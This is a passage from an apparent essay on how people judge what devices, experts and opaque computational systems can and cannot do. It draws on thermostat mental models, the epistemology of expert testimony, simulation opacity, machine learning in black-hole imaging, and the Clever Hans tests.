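The design stance also fails when a device breaks or when people use it for something its designer never considered. Someone who predicts from an alarm clock's purpose alone will expect it to ring even when its battery is flat. To predict what a damaged clock will do, people need some knowledge of its parts, or at least experience with other damaged clocks. Similarly, knowing what a phone is for doesn't help people predict whether it will survive a night in the freezer. These are serious weaknesses for judging limits, because devices reach their limits mostly when they are broken, overloaded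 or somewhere they were never meant to be.

Lawson gives an example from her own life. Scuba divers wear belts of lead weights so that they don't float, and she had adjusted hers so that she was only just buoyant in her diving suit. One evening she swam out to a boat to fetch three belts, for herself and two friends. She put on her own, took one of the others in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She had to drop the two loose belts to get back to the ladder. She had used these belts for years and knew enough to predict this, but divers normally wear one belt each, so she had never had to think about what three would do.

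### A wrong theory that heats the house

People sometimes form theories about their devices, and a theory can guide them well enough even if it is wrong. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) studied how Americans thought about their thermostats. A thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at a single speed. People who believe roughly this hold what Kempton called the feedback theory. Others hold the valve theory, which is that the thermostat works like a tap and turning it further makes the heat come out faster.

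The clearest defender of the valve theory was a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill. Bill compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator. When he was cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down again, although he felt a Puritan guilt about it. He thought a house stayed at an even temperature because its owner had found a setting at which the heat coming in matched the heat leaking out.

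Of the 12 people in Kempton's detailed interviews, two held the full valve theory and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of the residents questioned said a cold house would warm up sooner with the thermostat turned all the way up. Among 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. Kempton guessed from these small samples that between a quarter and half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

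The theory wrongly predicts that a furnace heats a house faster when the dial is set higher, so Bill overestimates what the furnace can do. Suppose a furnace warms a house by five degrees Fahrenheit an hour, and the house is at 55 degrees. It will reach 65 degrees in two hours whether the dial is set to 65 or 85, but at 85 the furnace will keep heating past that point.

Bill's mistake rarely hurts him, though, because his theory gets so much else right. It correctly implies that higher settings burn more fuel, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. It also correctly implies that turning the heat down at night saves fuel. One woman's husband, who held the feedback theory, denied this because he thought the furnace would have to burn more fuel in the morning to warm up the cold furniture. He understood the thermostat better than Bill did but had no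 model of how a house loses heat, so he reached a worse conclusion.

Kempton sometimes goes too far in defending the valve theory. He points out that someone who comes in from the cold still feels chilly when the air reaches the right temperature, because the walls and their clothes are still cold. It is therefore sensible to turn the dial up too high for a while, which he says follows from the valve theory and not from the feedback theory. But someone who holds the feedback theory and still feels chilly can also turn up the dial. The valve theory also doesn't rule out the mistake made by Bill, the husband, who could just as easily worry about having to open the valve wider in the morning.

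Still, Kempton is right that daily life gives Bill little reason to change his mind. Whenever he turns up the dial, the house gets warmer, as both theories predict. To tell them apart, he would have to time how long the house took to reach 65 degrees at two different settings, which few people do. When he noticed his parents' furnace switching itself on and off at night, he decided that some thermostats must be more sophisticated than others. During the interview he worked out part of the feedback theory for himself, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

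Later researchers have had trouble sorting people into Kempton's two groups. A British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found people with distinct and inaccurate ideas about their heating. It placed some of these ideas under the feedback theory but found the other categories ambiguous. Behavior is also hard to interpret. Kempton had hourly thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey but no interviews with their residents. In *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, which followed 47 flats for a year, about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls, so their behavior doesn't show which theory they held, if any.

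### What the owner borrows

Much of what owners know about a device comes from other devices of the same kind. Someone who buys a phone from an unfamiliar company expects to charge it every day or two because other phones need that. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people carry skeletal frameworks of expectations like this and fill in the details when they need them. Relying on these expectations takes little effort and is usually accurate, but it goes wrong when something looks like a familiar kind of device and works differently inside. An induction hob looks like any other glass-topped hob, so a cook who has always used copper pans will be surprised that most of them stay cold on it.

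People learn some of these limits from manuals. A phone's manual may state that the phone survives for half an hour under a metre of water, so the owner learns the result of the manufacturer's test without repeating it. But the manual probably doesn't cover salt water, or a phone with a cracked case. A stated limit may also be far from the real one. A lift with a sign that says "eight people" was almost certainly built to hold more than that.

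Owners seem to treat the knowledge of the people behind the manual as partly their own. Sloman and the cognitive scientist Philip Fernbach call this the community of knowledge. Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested the idea in four experiments, reported in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*. In the first (Brown University, 2016), 69 participants read about invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system that rained helium. Some read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not understand it yet. Neither group received an explanation. Participants rated their own understanding low, but those who believed that scientists understood the rock rated theirs slightly higher.

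This did not happen when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. The effect seems to depend on whether people think they could get the explanation if they wanted it, which would make the feeling somewhat reasonable. For most practical purposes, someone who can quickly find out whether their phone is waterproof is nearly as well off as someone who already knows. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the effect in China as well, as they had predicted. However, the effect is small, and the participants were rating their understanding of imaginary rocks. The experiments don't show that the same feeling leads people to misjudge what a real device can do.

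People also need to know whom to ask. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argue that adults have a strong sense of how knowledge is clustered in other people's minds. The owner of a device with a dead battery, for example, knows not to ask a plumber about it. Knowing whom to ask probably helps the owner more than any theory about batteries.

Everyone may be relying on somebody else's knowledge. Rabb warned in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study reveals people's inflated senses of their own knowledge* (2017) that this can produce an echo chamber in which nobody has a thorough understanding. Each buyer of a gadget may trust it because earlier buyers did, which could partly explain how fake bomb detectors stayed in use. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will get worse as search engines and AI make answers easier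 to get, since people tend to count what they could look up as something they know and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one. This is a forecast, though it follows fairly naturally from the experiments.

### Is it rational to take an expert's word?

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a belief borrowed in this way can be reasonable. Suppose an expert has good evidence for a claim, and a lay person lacks that evidence but has good reasons to think the expert has it. Hardwig says the lay person then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if they have never investigated the matter, aren't competent to do so, and can't assess, or perhaps even understand, the expert's evidence. He says he is in this position with the theory of relativity, since he struggled with first-year calculus and doubts that he could ever follow the proof.

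His main argument is that treating borrowed beliefs as irrational leads to the absurd conclusion that people become less rational as their society learns more, since no one could check everything that is known in a modern society. He also rejects the ideal of always thinking for oneself, because anyone who tried to live by it would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything. He concludes that it is rational for lay people to defer to the experts they acknowledge, and sometimes to refuse to think for themselves.

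Relying on a chain of people who trust one another works only if the chain ends with someone who has the evidence. If I believe that phones can't make gold because my teacher said so, and she believes it because a textbook said so, then the textbook must ultimately rely on a chemist who knows why. Without that person, the chain doesn't support my belief, however long it is, and I usually can't trace it far enough to check.

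Hardwig makes the odd claim that a lay person's reasons for believing an expert are not evidence for what the expert says, only evidence that the expert knows what she is talking about. He argues that the total case for what she says is no stronger after the lay person hears of her evidence than before. This is true of the whole community's case, but the lay person's own case has become much stronger. The Indian prince who hears about ice from a reliable traveller has better reason to believe in ice than he had the day before. Hardwig concedes in a note that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means, and says that most of his argument would hold either way.

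Another objection is that deferring to experts shuts down debate. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, raises it while accepting that public officials can't avoid depending on experts and that following them is presumptively rational. This leaves him with a dilemma, because he doesn't think the remedy is for everyone to master every field. Hardwig could reply that lay people remain free to raise objections. He allows that they might even raise a devastating one, but they would need an expert to tell them whether it was devastating. Grygieńć concludes that the problem of dependence has no convincing solution and that the only hope is to find ways around it.

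### Choosing between two experts

Hardwig's account works best when there is only one expert or all the experts agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers the harder case of a novice who has to choose between two people who both claim to be experts but contradict each other. He objects to Hardwig calling the novice's trust "blind", because a novice who lacks the experts' reasons for their claims may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's.

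Suppose two engineers disagree about whether an old lift marked for four people can carry a 400-kilogram safe, and the safe's owner knows nothing about lifts. Goldman lists five sources of evidence the owner might use to decide which engineer to believe.

The owner can listen to the engineers' arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field and the novice can't check it, and exoteric if it lies outside the field and the novice may be able to. Most of what the engineers say about cable fatigue will be esoteric, so the owner can't directly judge who is right. But the owner may notice that one engineer answers every point the other makes, while the other never answers hers. Goldman thinks this is some indication of greater expertise. One objection is that this mostly rewards people who are good at arguing, since a confident fraud always has an answer. Goldman agrees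 that speed and polish are poor signs, but his test is whether a challenge goes unanswered. This helps, but the owner still can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so arguments alone should move them only a little.

A second possibility is to ask more engineers and count how many are on each side. Goldman objects to counting heads with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than one, and the same is true of the sailors who all brought the Indian prince the same rumour.

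An engineer who partly copies another's answer adds some evidence, but less than an independent engineer would. Suppose the owner starts with even odds that the lift will hold, and one engineer's assurance raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. Agreement from a second, equally good and independent engineer would raise them to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second engineer has heard the first one's answer and does only some checking of his own, he might agree with her nine times in ten when she is right and six times in ten when she is wrong. His agreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which makes them 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

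The philosopher David Coady has argued, against Goldman, that the number of people who share a view can be evidence for it. One argument for this is that followers usually have to choose whom to follow. If they chose the guru because his lifts never fell, their number is some evidence that he is reliable. But that evidence comes from the guru's record, so the owner would do better to look at the record itself.

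The owner might instead check the engineers' qualifications, or ask people in the trade which engineer is better. Goldman treats degrees and licences as a kind of agreement, because an examiner passes students who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiner accepts. This is also a weakness, because a school of astrology can examine its students strictly and award them diplomas. Courts in the United States have faced the same problem with scientific testimony. From 1923, they could admit it only if the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field, but in 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance just one of four criteria, along with peer review. The best reply to the worry about astrologers is that a qualification is worth as much as its holders' results, and licensed engineers have built a great many lifts that work.

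The fourth source on Goldman's list is evidence of interests and biases. If the engineer who says the lift is unsafe also sells lifts, the owner has a reason to discount her opinion. But finding a motive doesn't settle the matter, because nearly everybody has some interest. The other engineer may want to please a client who is in a hurry to move the safe, and the engineer who sells lifts may be right. If she says instead that the old lift is fine, the owner should probably believe her, because she is speaking against her own interest.

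The last of the five, the experts' track records, seems to me the most useful. Goldman argues that a novice who can't check a claim when an expert makes it may be able to check it later. Few people can check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but anybody can look at the sky on the day. A novice can also see whether a repaired machine works. If one engineer has often approved heavy loads, and none of those lifts has failed, the owner can know this without understanding cables.

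Track records are much less useful for judging claims about what a device cannot do. Suppose the cautious engineer has told fifty clients that their lifts couldn't carry a heavy load, and all fifty used the stairs. Her record would look spotless whether she was an excellent judge or just a nervous one, because nobody tested her warnings. Only clients who ignored a warning could show whether it was right, and there may not be many of them.

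Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people, along with the skill to answer new questions. *What Do Experts Know* points out that a student who has taken one chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people but isn't an expert. A stricter threshold might exclude the student, but it wouldn't help the owner of the safe, who can't count an engineer's true beliefs about lifts and has to go by outward signs.

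*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes a more radical objection. It argues that evidence of this kind won't reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified judgement, and that philosophers should give up the problem. This is probably right about close disputes between two respectable engineers, but it seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because many real disputes aren't close. If forty engineers with no stake in the matter have inspected the lift separately and one salesman disagrees with them, the owner can easily decide whom to believe.

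The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic in a 2011 paper on democracy and lay assessments of scientific testimony. She argued that citizens who can't judge the science behind public policy can still judge the scientists. In her view, they should ask whether a person is trained and active in the relevant field, is honest, and behaves responsibly towards critics, for example by submitting work to peer review and not repeating claims that others have refuted. They should then check whether the people who pass these tests agree. She tried the method on global warming and concluded that anybody with an ordinary education and web access could apply it easily.

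Her method would also work on many claims about devices. Suppose a company sells a phone app that it says repels mosquitoes with sound. A buyer who knows nothing about insect hearing can still look up whether the company employs anyone who studies mosquitoes, whether it has published a test, and how it responds when entomologists complain.

One objection is that these checks rely on trust in institutions that some people distrust. A person who thinks that journals suppress the truth will see a scientist's failure to publish as a sign of integrity. Anderson can answer that some of her checks don't depend on journals. For example, anyone can compare a quotation with the original to see whether a writer has distorted it. But she also admitted that American public opinion on global warming was far from the scientific consensus, and she looked for the causes in the culture of political debate.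 If people don't reach the answer that these checks give, either they aren't using them or the checks are harder than they look.

### When the experts disagree, or there aren't any

Sometimes the owner of the safe will check everything and still not know which engineer to believe. Some philosophers would even say that a field has no experts if equally informed people persistently disagree in it, as they do in religion and politics. Hardwig admits that it is often excruciating to work out who the real experts are, as when a patient gets two conflicting diagnoses, but he insists that the patient should not make a third diagnosis themselves.

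The owner can still look for what the engineers agree on. Both accept that the lift can carry four people, who together weigh about 300 kilograms, and both would presumably agree that it can't carry a car. So the limit is above 300 kilograms and well below the weight of a car. If the owner can take the safe apart and send it up in two loads of 200 kilograms, the dispute no longer matters. If not, they can compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Hiring a crane they didn't need is much less bad than dropping the safe down the shaft, so they can easily decide to hire the crane without knowing which engineer is right.

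A newly invented system is harder to judge because most of Goldman's sources are missing. It has no track record, no institution yet awards a qualification in it, and commentators who agree about it may all have read the same announcement. People from related fields can help with some of its parts. A battery engineer could have said a lot about the first mobile phone's battery, but perhaps little about how people would use the phone or which part would wear out first.

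The only remaining source is the makers, who know more about the system than anyone else but also have the most to gain from exaggerating what it can do. Outsiders may be unable to assess their arguments. Hardwig accepts that if people cannot find out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible." The first person to buy a phone had to rely on the manufacturer's claims, but buyers today can rely on millions of earlier owners, repairers who have opened thousands of phones, and rival companies that have a reason to expose false claims.

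## Can a process be opaque to the scientists who built it?

Borrowed knowledge ultimately depends on someone who has the evidence. For a machine, that person is usually its maker, but even the maker may not be able to follow what it does. Scientists study the climate, epidemics and black holes with computer simulations, which start from an initial state and calculate how it would change in small time steps. The scientists choose the equations and write the code, yet they often can't explain why a simulation gave the answer it did.

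Philosophers disagree about what the scientists are missing in such cases of epistemic opacity, and whether the scientists need it to trust the result.

### Humphreys's two definitions

Most of the debate starts from two definitions the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the steps that matter for trusting its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those steps.

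A short program that baffles a student may become clear after a few days of study, so it is opaque to the student only temporarily. A large simulation has too many steps for people to check. A modern computer can perform a billion additions in about a second, but a person checking one per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years. A thousand people could share that work and finish in 12 days. If the simulation took a million billion steps, as a large one may, the same thousand people would need about 32,000 years. Studying harder wouldn't help them, so the simulation is essentially opaque to human beings, including the ones who wrote it.

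Unlike the chimpanzee with the air conditioner, these scientists could understand any single step if they looked at it. They just don't have time to look at them all.

Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that the definitions leave it unclear which steps matter. You can divide the same simulation into steps in many ways. If a step is one day of weather over the whole Earth, each step plainly matters, but there are few enough for scientists to look at the result of each one. If a step is a single addition, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. Either way, it is hard to say that scientists are ignorant of the steps that matter.

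Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat a run of a simulation as a long argument. The equations and the initial state are its premises, each calculation is an inference, and the output is the conclusion. A person can fail to know this argument in two ways. They may have no access to the steps, since a computer discards most of its intermediate numbers almost as soon as it has produced them. Or they may have access but be unable to survey the steps, which means checking them all in the time they have. A complete printout would give scientists access to a simulation's steps, but they still couldn't survey them. Durán and Formanek's definition joins the two conditions with "and", but their discussion treats either failure as enough.

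The idea of surveying comes from the philosophy of mathematics. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map, but they needed a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether a proof that nobody can check by hand is a proof in the traditional sense. By contrast, Durán and Formanek describe a programmer who knows a processor's circuits and writes a machine code program that displays "hello world". The program is not opaque to the programmer, who can justify every step. Defining opacity in terms of surveying avoids Beisbart's problem, because nobody can check the whole of a large simulation by hand, however they divide it up.

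### Would better software solve the problem?

Julian Newman objected that opacity is only a symptom of bad engineering. Good programmers build software out of modules, each with a clearly defined job, so they can test each module separately and trace an error to its source. Newman concluded that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", and that scientists who can't follow their simulations should learn to write them better.

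Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself creates some opacity. A programmer who needs a square root can call a module without seeing how it computes the result. Computer scientists call this information hiding, and it is a large part of what makes modules useful. But the programmer can still open the module and read it, so the example doesn't show that good engineering makes the details inaccessible.

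They could reply better by pointing to the number of routes through a program, which the philosopher John Symons and his co-author Jack Horner have emphasised. A program with 60 yes-or-no branches in a row has about a billion billion possible routes, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 36 years. Newman could answer that if each branch sits in its own module, 120 tests are enough, two for each. This is right as long as the modules don't affect one another, but in a climate simulation they do. The British Met Office's HadCM3 has one component for the atmosphere and another for the ocean, and the two exchange information once per simulated day throughout the simulation. Programmers can show that each component works without learning what the two will do together over a century. Newman's advice would probably prevent many mistakes, but it wouldn't make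 the outcome easy to follow.

### Checking every step without understanding

Beisbart imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows every relevant calculation in a simulation and has confirmed that each one is correct. He argues that she may still not understand the simulation, even though it is fully surveyable for her. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at a certain step and exceeded 0.8 one step earlier, but she may not see that the second fact is part of the reason for the first. She also may not be able to tell what would have happened if some step had gone differently.

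In a study from 2000, HadCM3 gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Susan could confirm that the computer had solved the equations correctly. But she might have no idea how the figure would change if the simulation treated clouds differently, or what would have to change for the rise to be only 0.32 metres. A model of a mechanism is meant to answer such questions, so Susan can know every step of the computation without having a model of it.

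Climate scientists do change a simulation's treatment of clouds and run it again, and Beisbart accepts that this helps. But he cites an estimate that a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours on one type of processor to simulate a single month. At that rate, simulating the 110 years to 2100 would take 220 days and answer only one question. Faster computers reduce this problem. The more important limit is that scientists who rerun a simulation are doing what Newton could do with the phone. They try a case and see what happens, and this tells them mainly about that case.

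Beisbart therefore defines opacity more broadly, as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just built it and used it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. He thinks the knowledge is often not too hard to get. The scientists know a true explanation of the 0.44 metres: "The model started in this state, it follows these equations, and the computer solved them well enough." But they lack the understanding they would need to work out the results in similar cases.

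In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested some real scientists' methods in a situation much like Susan's. Many neuroscientists believe that they mainly lack data, and that recording enough brain cells would show them how the brain processes information. Nobody can check whether this would work on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording therefore took a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level, and studied it as if it were a brain.

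The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran several early home computers. Jonas and Kording simulated it playing three video games, including Donkey Kong, and could record anything that happened in it. In one experiment they disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Some transistors proved necessary for one game but not for the other two. Each transistor does some small general job, such as helping to add two digits, which one game happens to need and the others don't, so it would be wrong to conclude that any of them is specific to Donkey Kong. *A dynamical perspective*, a later article about gene activity in single cells, reports that the standard methods of neuroscience did not yield a satisfying explanation of how the chip worked.

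The experiment shows that full access to the parts isn't enough without the right ideas about what to look for, as with the householder who had the air conditioner's blueprint. It doesn't rule out getting a model from the parts, since the chip's engineers had one, and someone who knew to look for logic gates would presumably do much better. The experiment also shows that people can know a limit without having a model. Jonas and Kording learned with near certainty that a chip without a particular transistor can't run a particular game, but their results gave them no way to work out whether the same damaged chip could run an untested fourth game.

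### Degrees and levels of opacity

Understanding comes in degrees, so opacity probably does too. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that philosophers have mostly treated opacity as something a process either has or lacks, when scientists spend much of their time reducing it. His example is a pendulum, which obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ is the angle of the string, L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. Standard methods can't turn this into a formula for the angle at each moment, so scientists have a computer work out the motion in small steps. But when the swings are small, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation with a simple solution for a pendulum released from an angle θ₀:

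θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

Anyone who can read this formula can predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried. For example, if you make the string four times as long, each swing will take twice as long.

Scientists can also calculate where the shortcut stops working. Sin θ equals θ − θ³/6 plus smaller terms, so replacing it with θ overstates the pull on the pendulum by only 0.5% at 10 degrees, but by 21% at 60 degrees. A clockmaker can therefore decide how wide a swing to allow without testing any clocks.

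San Pedro considers the objection that a problem that has a formula is no longer a computer simulation, so he has replaced the opaque process instead of making it clearer. He answers that this depends on how broadly we use the word "simulation". The objection seems right if we use the word narrowly, but it matters little, because scientists who want to know how a pendulum behaves don't care whether they have clarified a simulation or found a way to do without one. He also has the more serious worry that the expert's judgement that a shortcut is safe may itself be hard to inspect, which would only move the opacity from the computer to the expert. This isn't a problem for the pendulum, since anybody can check the error, but many of the shortcuts in a climate simulation have no such neat formula.

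People can also understand a program at one level but not at another. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes the algorithm, its realization in code, and the run of that code on particular hardware and data. Suppose a simulation that has worked for years gives absurd results on a new computer. The scientists who wrote it may understand the algorithm and can read every line of code, but to explain the results they need to know about the run. Creel recommends seeking whichever kind of transparency is most useful for the task.

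All of these accounts attribute opacity at least partly to the person, who is too slow, knows too little or has the limits all humans have. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity doesn't come from anyone's shortcomings and would remain if we corrected them. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* argues the opposite, that opacity always depends on particular people dealing with particular processes in the real world.

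If opacity just means not knowing the steps, Greif seems to be right, because a fast enough mind could know them all. But he also discusses the difference between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents, and the second may give Alvarado a better case. Unlike a brush stroke in a painting, which can stand for a branch, a single addition inside a climate simulation doesn't stand for anything. A mind that could survey every addition instantly would still have to look outside the computer to find out whether the simulation had anything to do with the climate.

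### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Scientists may not need to follow a simulation to trust it. We trust a good thermometer because it has been right, though few of us could say why mercury expands. Durán and Formanek defend this idea, which they call computational reliabilism. They adapt it from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In one of Goldman's examples, a good cup of espresso today is more likely to be followed by another tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine made it by luck. On Durán and Formanek's view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended the view to medical AI.

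Goldman's theory doesn't require the coffee drinker to know that the machine is reliable. But Durán and Formanek require scientists to be able to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to check a simulation. For example, some simulations of how neighborhoods become segregated start by scattering people at random, and if the random-number generator is faulty, the result is worthless. So the scientists need a reason to trust the generator, and a reason to trust whatever test they used on it. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

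They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable.

The strongest is verification and validation. Scientists verify a simulation by checking that the computer solves the equations correctly, often by running it on problems whose solutions they already know. They validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the real world. Beisbart objects that validation has nothing to do with opacity as Durán and Formanek define it, since matching the measurements doesn't show that the computer carried out the derivation correctly. This is a fair point about the definition, but scientists who want to trust a forecast need both checks, because verification can miss that the equations are wrong, and validation can miss a bug if the results match past measurements by luck.

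Another source is robustness analysis, in which scientists build several different simulations and see which results they share. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts in detail. The other divided the population into regions linked by travel and assumed that people within each region mixed evenly. Both put the peak of the epidemic at nearly the same time, but the second had 5% to 10% more of the population catching the disease, a difference the researchers traced to the assumption of even mixing. So they had more reason to trust the timing than the size. Agreement is weaker evidence when the simulations share assumptions, because their results are then not independent.

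Scientists can also check how well the techniques in a simulation have worked in the past, including where they failed. If a method for dividing the ocean into a grid has worked in fifty earlier projects, it deserves more trust than a new one.

The last source is the knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and decide which results are believable. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence on its own, though they think it has to carry more weight than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. But experts who throw out every unexpected result will also throw out the correct ones.

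### Where does the tested range end?

All four sources can give scientists good reasons to trust a simulation under conditions like those they have tested, though even there a clean record doesn't rule out rare failures. Judging a simulation's limits also requires knowing where those conditions end, and computational reliabilism helps much less with that.

Goldman's espresso machine will probably work tomorrow if tomorrow is similar to today, but its record doesn't show which similarities matter, just as the Indian prince's experience of water didn't. Suppose the machine has made a thousand good cups in a town with soft water, and its owner moves to a town with hard water, where limescale may ruin it within months. The record supports "this machine makes good espresso" and "this machine makes good espresso with soft water" equally well, but the two lead to different predictions about the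 new town. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have raised it as an objection to reliabilism for decades.

A case from cosmology shows how abruptly a system can reach its limits. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that a team trained on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. Given a single galaxy, the system could estimate, to within about 10%, how much matter that galaxy's universe contained. But a system trained on galaxies from one family of simulations couldn't do this for galaxies from another, even though scientists had built both families to imitate the same real universe. No number of successes within the first family would have revealed the problem, and the team could not easily find out what the system had learned from one family that failed to carry over to the other.

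Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a long record of success in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one. But somebody has to decide whether a new case belongs to a different domain, and each of their four sources gives only part of the answer. Validation shows where scientists have compared a simulation with measurements, and they need some theory to extend the comparison further. Robustness analysis can provide a warning, because simulations that agreed within the tested range often start to disagree outside it, but they may also agree and all be wrong. Experts can say that hard water is a relevant change and a new kitchen isn't, because they know something about how the machine works.

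So a reliabilist who wants to know where to stop trusting a process may have to look inside it, at least a little. For related reasons, Creel objects to treating opaque systems as mere instruments, since scientists then find it harder to explain their results and to spot artifacts, which are features that come from the method rather than the world. This is a much stronger objection to computational reliabilism as an account of how we know what a simulation can't do than as an account of why we may believe today's forecast, where it isn't decisive.

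### Black holes

Astronomers who photograph black holes can't visit them or recreate the conditions near them on Earth. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world to give them the resolution of a single dish as wide as the planet. But the linked telescopes collect only a small part of the data such a dish would collect, so very different images can fit the same data. The astronomers use algorithms to fill the gaps.

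The astronomers make each image with several algorithms and many settings to find out which parts they can trust. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy, most of the images show a ring, but the bright spots on the ring move depending on the method. The astronomers found this limit of their technique by comparing the images, so they trust the ring and treat the positions of the spots as artifacts.

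Doboszewski and Elder ask when astronomers could also trust machine learning here, even if nobody can say how it reaches its results. They set four conditions:

- The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- The scientists must keep track of the biases that their own choices may introduce.
- They must test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
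- If they use it beyond that domain, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

A search for asteroids in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope shows why some people think opacity can be harmless. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and scientists trained a neural network on the volunteers' answers. The network then picked out 2,487 more possible trails, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701, or about 68%. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, because an expert could look at each picture. But the check was necessary, since almost a third of the network's finds failed it.

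Doboszewski and Elder worry most about opacity in how astronomers interpret their images of Sagittarius A*, a process that involves no machine learning. The astronomers simulate hot gas swirling around a black hole and compare the results with eleven facts from observation. Five of these come from the telescope's data and include the size of the source, four come from other observations, and two concern how much the source varies over time. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven, but two matched the nine that don't concern variation under every version of the calculations. Six less conventional simulations seemed at first to match all eleven, but each failed at least one test after longer runs.

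The astronomers couldn't tell what had gone wrong. They thought the simulations probably left out some physics, but they might also have mismeasured or misapplied one of the eleven facts, or the computer might have predicted it badly for numerical reasons. Doboszewski and Elder call this opacity harmful because the scientists don't know what to change, or even whether to change the simulations. Validation had revealed a failure, but without a better grasp of how each assumption affects the result, the astronomers couldn't tell whether they had found a limit of these particular simulations, a limit of that whole kind of simulation, or a mistake in their data.

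The images, including the ring they show, don't depend on these simulations, but some conclusions drawn from the images, such as estimates of the black hole's mass, are less secure. The simulations are also less of a concern for the much larger black hole in the galaxy M87, because a clear group of them reproduces what astronomers have observed there.

Astronomers went beyond the tested range when they used PRIMO, a machine-learning method, on M87. Its developers trained it on 30,720 snapshots from simulations of this type. It learned which fine details tend to accompany which coarse features, and used this to produce an image about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the extra detail, because no independent method can yet check it. Even agreement with the older images would be weaker evidence than it seems, because PRIMO's developers used an estimate of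 the black hole's mass that came partly from those images.

Astronomers who accept only independently checked detail may underestimate what PRIMO can do, because some of the extra detail it shows may well be real. Its developers were fairly cautious themselves and also published a version of the image blurred to the telescope's normal resolution. They used the distances between the telescopes to calculate the smallest detail that any algorithm can infer from the data. Any finer detail in an image must have come from the algorithm. Astronomers can apply this limit without knowing how PRIMO works, because it depends on the telescopes and not on the algorithm.

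## Can testing from the outside reveal what a system cannot do?

The astronomers who calculated how much detail a black-hole image could contain knew how far apart their telescopes were. A tester who knows nothing comparable about a system can still give it inputs and record its outputs. Careful tests of this kind have exposed limits missed by people who had watched the system for years. But one can prove that no finite number of trials can establish what an unknown machine will never do, unless the tester also knows something about what is inside it.

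### A horse that could not count

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years, and by 1904 Hans seemed able to read, add, tell the date and recognise musical notes. That September, a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo looked for tricks and found none.

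*Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes tests that varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, Pfungst held up cards so that only Hans could see the numbers, then repeated the test with the questioner looking. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
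|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

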